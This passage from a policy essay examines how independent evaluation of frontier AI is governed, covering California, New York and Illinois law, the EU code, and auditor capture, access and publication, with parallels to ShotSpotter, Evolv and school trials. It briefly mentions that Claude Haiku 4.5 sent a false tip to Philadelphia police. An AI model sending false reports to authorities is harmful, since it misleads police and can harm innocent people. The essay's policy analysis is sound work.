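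METR's outside assessment addresses speed more directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The size of the effect is uncertain, but in this case an outside evaluator with access to internal data supports the company's claim that AI is substantially speeding up its research.

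## Rules for outside evaluation of AI systems

In 2026, METR could review frontier models only on terms the developers accepted, because no American law required developers to let outsiders check their safety claims. That will partly change in 2028, when Illinois starts requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. However, the auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety rules, so a developer with weak rules could still pass.

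An outside evaluation can contradict a company's claim only if the company doesn't control who does the work, what they measure, what they see and what they publish. A bad result must also have consequences, or the company can ignore it. The police technologies had problems on all of these points, and the new AI laws deal with only some of them.

### What the laws require

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI:

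| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State how far outside evaluators were involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

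The laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A safety framework describes how the developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

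California and New York don't require developers to let outsiders test anything. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must describe its approach to using third parties and, for each new model, summarise how far they were involved. A developer that used no third parties could apparently comply by saying so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same two duties, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and reports.

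Legislators in both states had considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards, according to the California Assembly. An early draft of its successor, SB 53, required annual audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach".

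New York's original bill required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law omits this requirement. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state scaled back its requirements after pressure from the technology industry.

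The European Union gives outsiders a larger role. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but doesn't require outside testing. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models too, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public body can therefore choose both who evaluates a model and what they examine, which isn't possible under the three state laws.

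Government institutes such as Britain's AISI also choose their own tests, but they have generally relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. A developer that dislikes the results could therefore refuse access next time.

The US Congress hasn't passed an equivalent law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing an advanced model. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own only if that law requires equivalent audits.

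### Who hires and pays the evaluator

ShotSpotter's maker hired the auditors who checked its 97% accuracy figure. The auditors compared customers' complaints with one another instead of testing the microphones. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity set up in 2011, avoids this problem by requiring independent evaluation of the trials it funds, which test teaching programmes in schools.

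Nevill, in *Do EEF trials meet the new 'gold standard'?*, described the procedure in 2016, when the foundation had commissioned 121 evaluations:

1. Members of a panel of independent evaluators bid for each project, and the foundation checks them for academic conflicts of interest.
2. The foundation publishes the plan for the trial in advance, so nobody can choose the most flattering outcome afterwards.
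3. The evaluator approves the main test, which must correlate closely with national exams.
4. The foundation publishes the findings, whatever they are.

The third rule stops developers from designing tests to suit their own products. Nevill was responding to a review by Alan Ginsburg and Marshall Smith of 27 American maths trials. In five of the trials, the developer had designed the test, and in 12, at least one author had links to the developer.

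Some academics resisted independent evaluation, and two evaluations fell through because the developer refused it. Two is few compared with 121, but the developers who objected most strongly may never have applied for the funding.

The bigger difficulty is cost. According to Nevill, in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, the foundation had committed more than £110 million to evaluations of 190 programmes by 2019, or about £580,000 each. Its 150 randomised trials involved more than half the schools in England. Even so, many results were imprecise. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classified 40% of the trials they reviewed, which came from the foundation and a similar American funder, as uninformative. (They had originally published a figure of 57%, which they corrected.)

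Nevill replied that a trial also provides information about costs and delivery, and that schools benefit from learning that a popular programme isn't clearly better than what they already do. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the main estimate more precise. Larger trials would, but they cost more. Nevill estimates that detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take more than 800 schools. The number of schools needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 200 schools, and 0.2 about 50.

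Developers also complain that outsiders test programmes before schools have learned to run them properly. Nevill accepts that this happened in some early trials. The foundation responded by paying for more pilot work and measuring results in the second year of some programmes.

Nevill ran the foundation's evaluations, so this account of its success is a self-report. But the most damaging figure in the account comes from outside critics, who could calculate it because the foundation publishes its results.

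The arrangement works because the foundation has money that developers want. Governments that pay for police technology have the same power but have seldom used it. Kansas City bought its gunshot sensors with public money. If the funding had required an evaluation, the city could have installed the sensors in stages and in random order, which would have made the results much easier to interpret. Frontier AI companies don't depend on grants, so governments would have to require evaluations through legislation or use their power as customers.

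Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's results. But these rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to be lenient, which is one form of audit capture.

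Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial of a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report illegal pollution levels as legal, and the factories then polluted less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, also discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. Illinois could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditors itself. It already plans to charge developers for the cost of administering the law.

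### Who sets the question

New York's police and ShotSpotter's maker agreed on a performance score that counted every alert as a detected shooting, so false alerts could only help the company meet its target. A contract that penalised false alerts as well as missed shootings would have removed this advantage.

AI developers have even more control over what is evaluated, because each one writes the framework that Illinois's auditors will check it against. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) accurately calls the new duty a "compliance audit". In a substantive test, the evaluator would instead try to find out whether the model is safe.

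Suppose that, under its own framework, a developer must give each new model 50 attempts at a set of hacking tasks and add safeguards if more than 60% of the attempts succeed. A model succeeds 20 times, or 40%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor can check that the company ran all 50 attempts, recorded them honestly and applied its own threshold. The audit can be flawless even if 60% is far too high, or if the model would have succeeded 40 times with better tools. Only a substantive test could show that the model is more dangerous than the company thinks.

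The compliance audit also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. An auditor can easily show that a company made only 30 of the 50 attempts it committed to, but it is hard to show that a company broke a commitment to "appropriate testing." The Illinois law limits this vagueness by listing ten topics that every framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but it lets the developer set the thresholds.

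Still, compliance auditors can find out things that testers who have only the model can't, such as whether the company skipped a promised review, ignored a warning from its own staff or left an unfavourable result out of its report. The Illinois auditors must also assess a company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works as intended. That's an improvement on self-reporting, as long as nobody takes a clean audit as proof that the model is safe.

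The laws are also narrow in scope. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody was hurt and it didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations measures computing power, not ability, so a dangerous model could fall outside the laws if a company trained it more efficiently. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future.

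### What the evaluator gets to see

Chicago's inspector general had access to the police department's records on gunshot alerts, but most of the records didn't show what officers had found. Evaluators can't learn much from poor records, so before the system goes live, the buyer has to decide what staff will record. New York's discarded rule on repeatable tests would have set out in advance what AI developers had to record.

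Illinois law entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the law. The law doesn't specify whether they can also run the model. An auditor checking compliance could probably do most of the work from documents and interviews, so a developer might argue that access to the model is unnecessary.

Developers object that every outsider with access is a security risk. A leak could give competitors valuable research, or help someone steal or misuse a model. The Illinois law therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the company's premises. These precautions are sensible for the model itself and for details of dangerous abilities, but if they applied to everything, auditors would find it hard to redo a calculation or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Because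 the developer chooses the precautions, a dispute about what is reasonable could take up much of the audit time.

The European code is more specific about the access that substantive tests require. Companies that sign it agree that, after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the latter because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The code again makes an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe.

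Readers also need to know how much an evaluator saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels, from a limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Under this scale, a company couldn't describe both a week with the model and a year of full access simply as "audited". Tegan McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard that lists what companies should disclose in their own reports about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine-readable summary can still leave out the number of trials.

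### Who may publish

New York's police refused to publish their data on gunshot alerts, which became public only after public defenders obtained the log. There was a similar risk that information from METR would be kept from the public, because the AI companies could edit or block its text.

In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary of the findings. It may redact only what it must to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information.

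This answers the objection about trade secrets, but it leaves the developer in charge of what the public reads first. The law doesn't require the auditor to write the summary or to say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive a redacted copy. (Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the legislators may have expected officials to get some.)

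The early draft of California's SB 53 had a better arrangement, under which the auditor would have sent a fair summary directly to the attorney general. A state could combine the two by having the auditor send the full report to officials in confidence, write the public summary, and state whether a reader of the redacted version could reach the same conclusions.

Independent researchers without a contract also find problems. They often test public models without permission, and a company can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue if the tests break its terms of use. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, a "safe harbour" from legal action for researchers who test in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. The European code contains a version of this safe harbour, in which signatories promise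 not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing findings. To qualify, evaluators must follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers inside AI companies. An employee who works on critical safety risks can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, and the developer may not punish them for it. These rules don't cover an academic who discovers the same danger from outside the company.

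### What follows from a bad result

New York renewed its ShotSpotter contract after a critical audit, and police use of face matching expanded in London after the disappointing pilot at railway stations. The vendor faced no automatic penalty for the poor result in either case. A contract could require the vendor to pass an agreed test before each renewal and allow the buyer to leave if the vendor fails.

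The Illinois law doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or fails to hire an auditor, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits will probably worry developers more.

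All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can defend a false statement by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A developer that ran a weak test and honestly believed the result might have a good defence.

### The case against Evolv

Federal regulators can also act against claims that a company can't support. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its AI weapons scanners, which more than 800 schools were using. Evolv had allegedly advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

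According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone used it to stab a student. The school then increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. (It is unclear from the FTC's announcement whether this means half of all alarms or half of the people without weapons, which would be much worse.) Detection "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user", the FTC explained, according to NBC Chicago. A seller could therefore test for missed weapons at one setting and false alarms at another, then advertise two accurate figures that no scanner can achieve at the same time.

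SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reports the company's response that the case concerned past marketing and that "our technology works". Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Cera and Koppelman note in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the company paid no fine.

The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) permanently bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, test results and other aspects of performance unless it already has good evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. This is stricter than the state AI laws, because Evolv violates the order if it makes a claim without this evidence, even if nobody shows that the claim is false. But the order doesn't require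 independent testers or publication, so a school still can't check the evidence.

The order also gave schools 60 days to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools didn't qualify if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more, or had later bought more. Evolv (2025) announced that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled.

The 92% shows that most of these schools didn't want to leave, and it may even understate satisfaction, since the order excluded customers who had liked the scanners enough to buy more. But it doesn't measure accuracy. A school rarely finds out about a weapon the scanner missed, and cancelling meant finding a replacement. All five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. SoundThinking's 99% renewal rate has the same weakness.

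Evolv has kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). The case may have made its advertising more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have driven many buyers away.

The right to cancel was also the most disputed part of the settlement. Holyoak (2024), one of the five commissioners, supported the complaint but opposed this remedy. Ferguson (2024) accepted the remedy in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* but considered it close to the limit of the FTC's authority.

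Federal policy has since become more favourable to AI companies. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool, partly because the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first result of a government plan requiring the agency to review all its existing orders. The Evolv order appears to still be in force, and its legal basis is stronger because the case concerned what the company itself told schools, whereas Rytr was accused of supplying a tool that customers could use to deceive people. Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive say the agency has kept its full authority over deceptive claims about AI.

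### Cost and the shortage of evaluators

Evaluation is expensive, but it often costs much less than the product. The federal research on gunshot detection in Kansas City and Chicago cost about 1% of what New York had paid for ShotSpotter by June 2023. A separate evaluation makes less sense for a small town with a few cameras, because the study would probably be too small to detect a realistic effect. Such towns would do better to pool their money and test the technology together, as the Education Endowment Foundation does for schools.

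AI companies with revenues above $500 million will have more trouble finding qualified auditors than paying for them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as the first of its kind in any state. The first audits under the law are due about 18 months after the governor signed it. Auditors need experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, so a general auditing firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. Many of the people with the most relevant experience presumably work for the developers, used to work for them, or may want to.

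A guaranteed demand for audits should encourage more people to train as auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes plans for expanding the field. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors at first. Illinois compromises by banning financial interests between the developer and the auditing firm, but only requiring the firm to disclose the conflicts of individual staff. Readers of the report should at least be able to find out if an auditor's lead specialist left the developer six months earlier.
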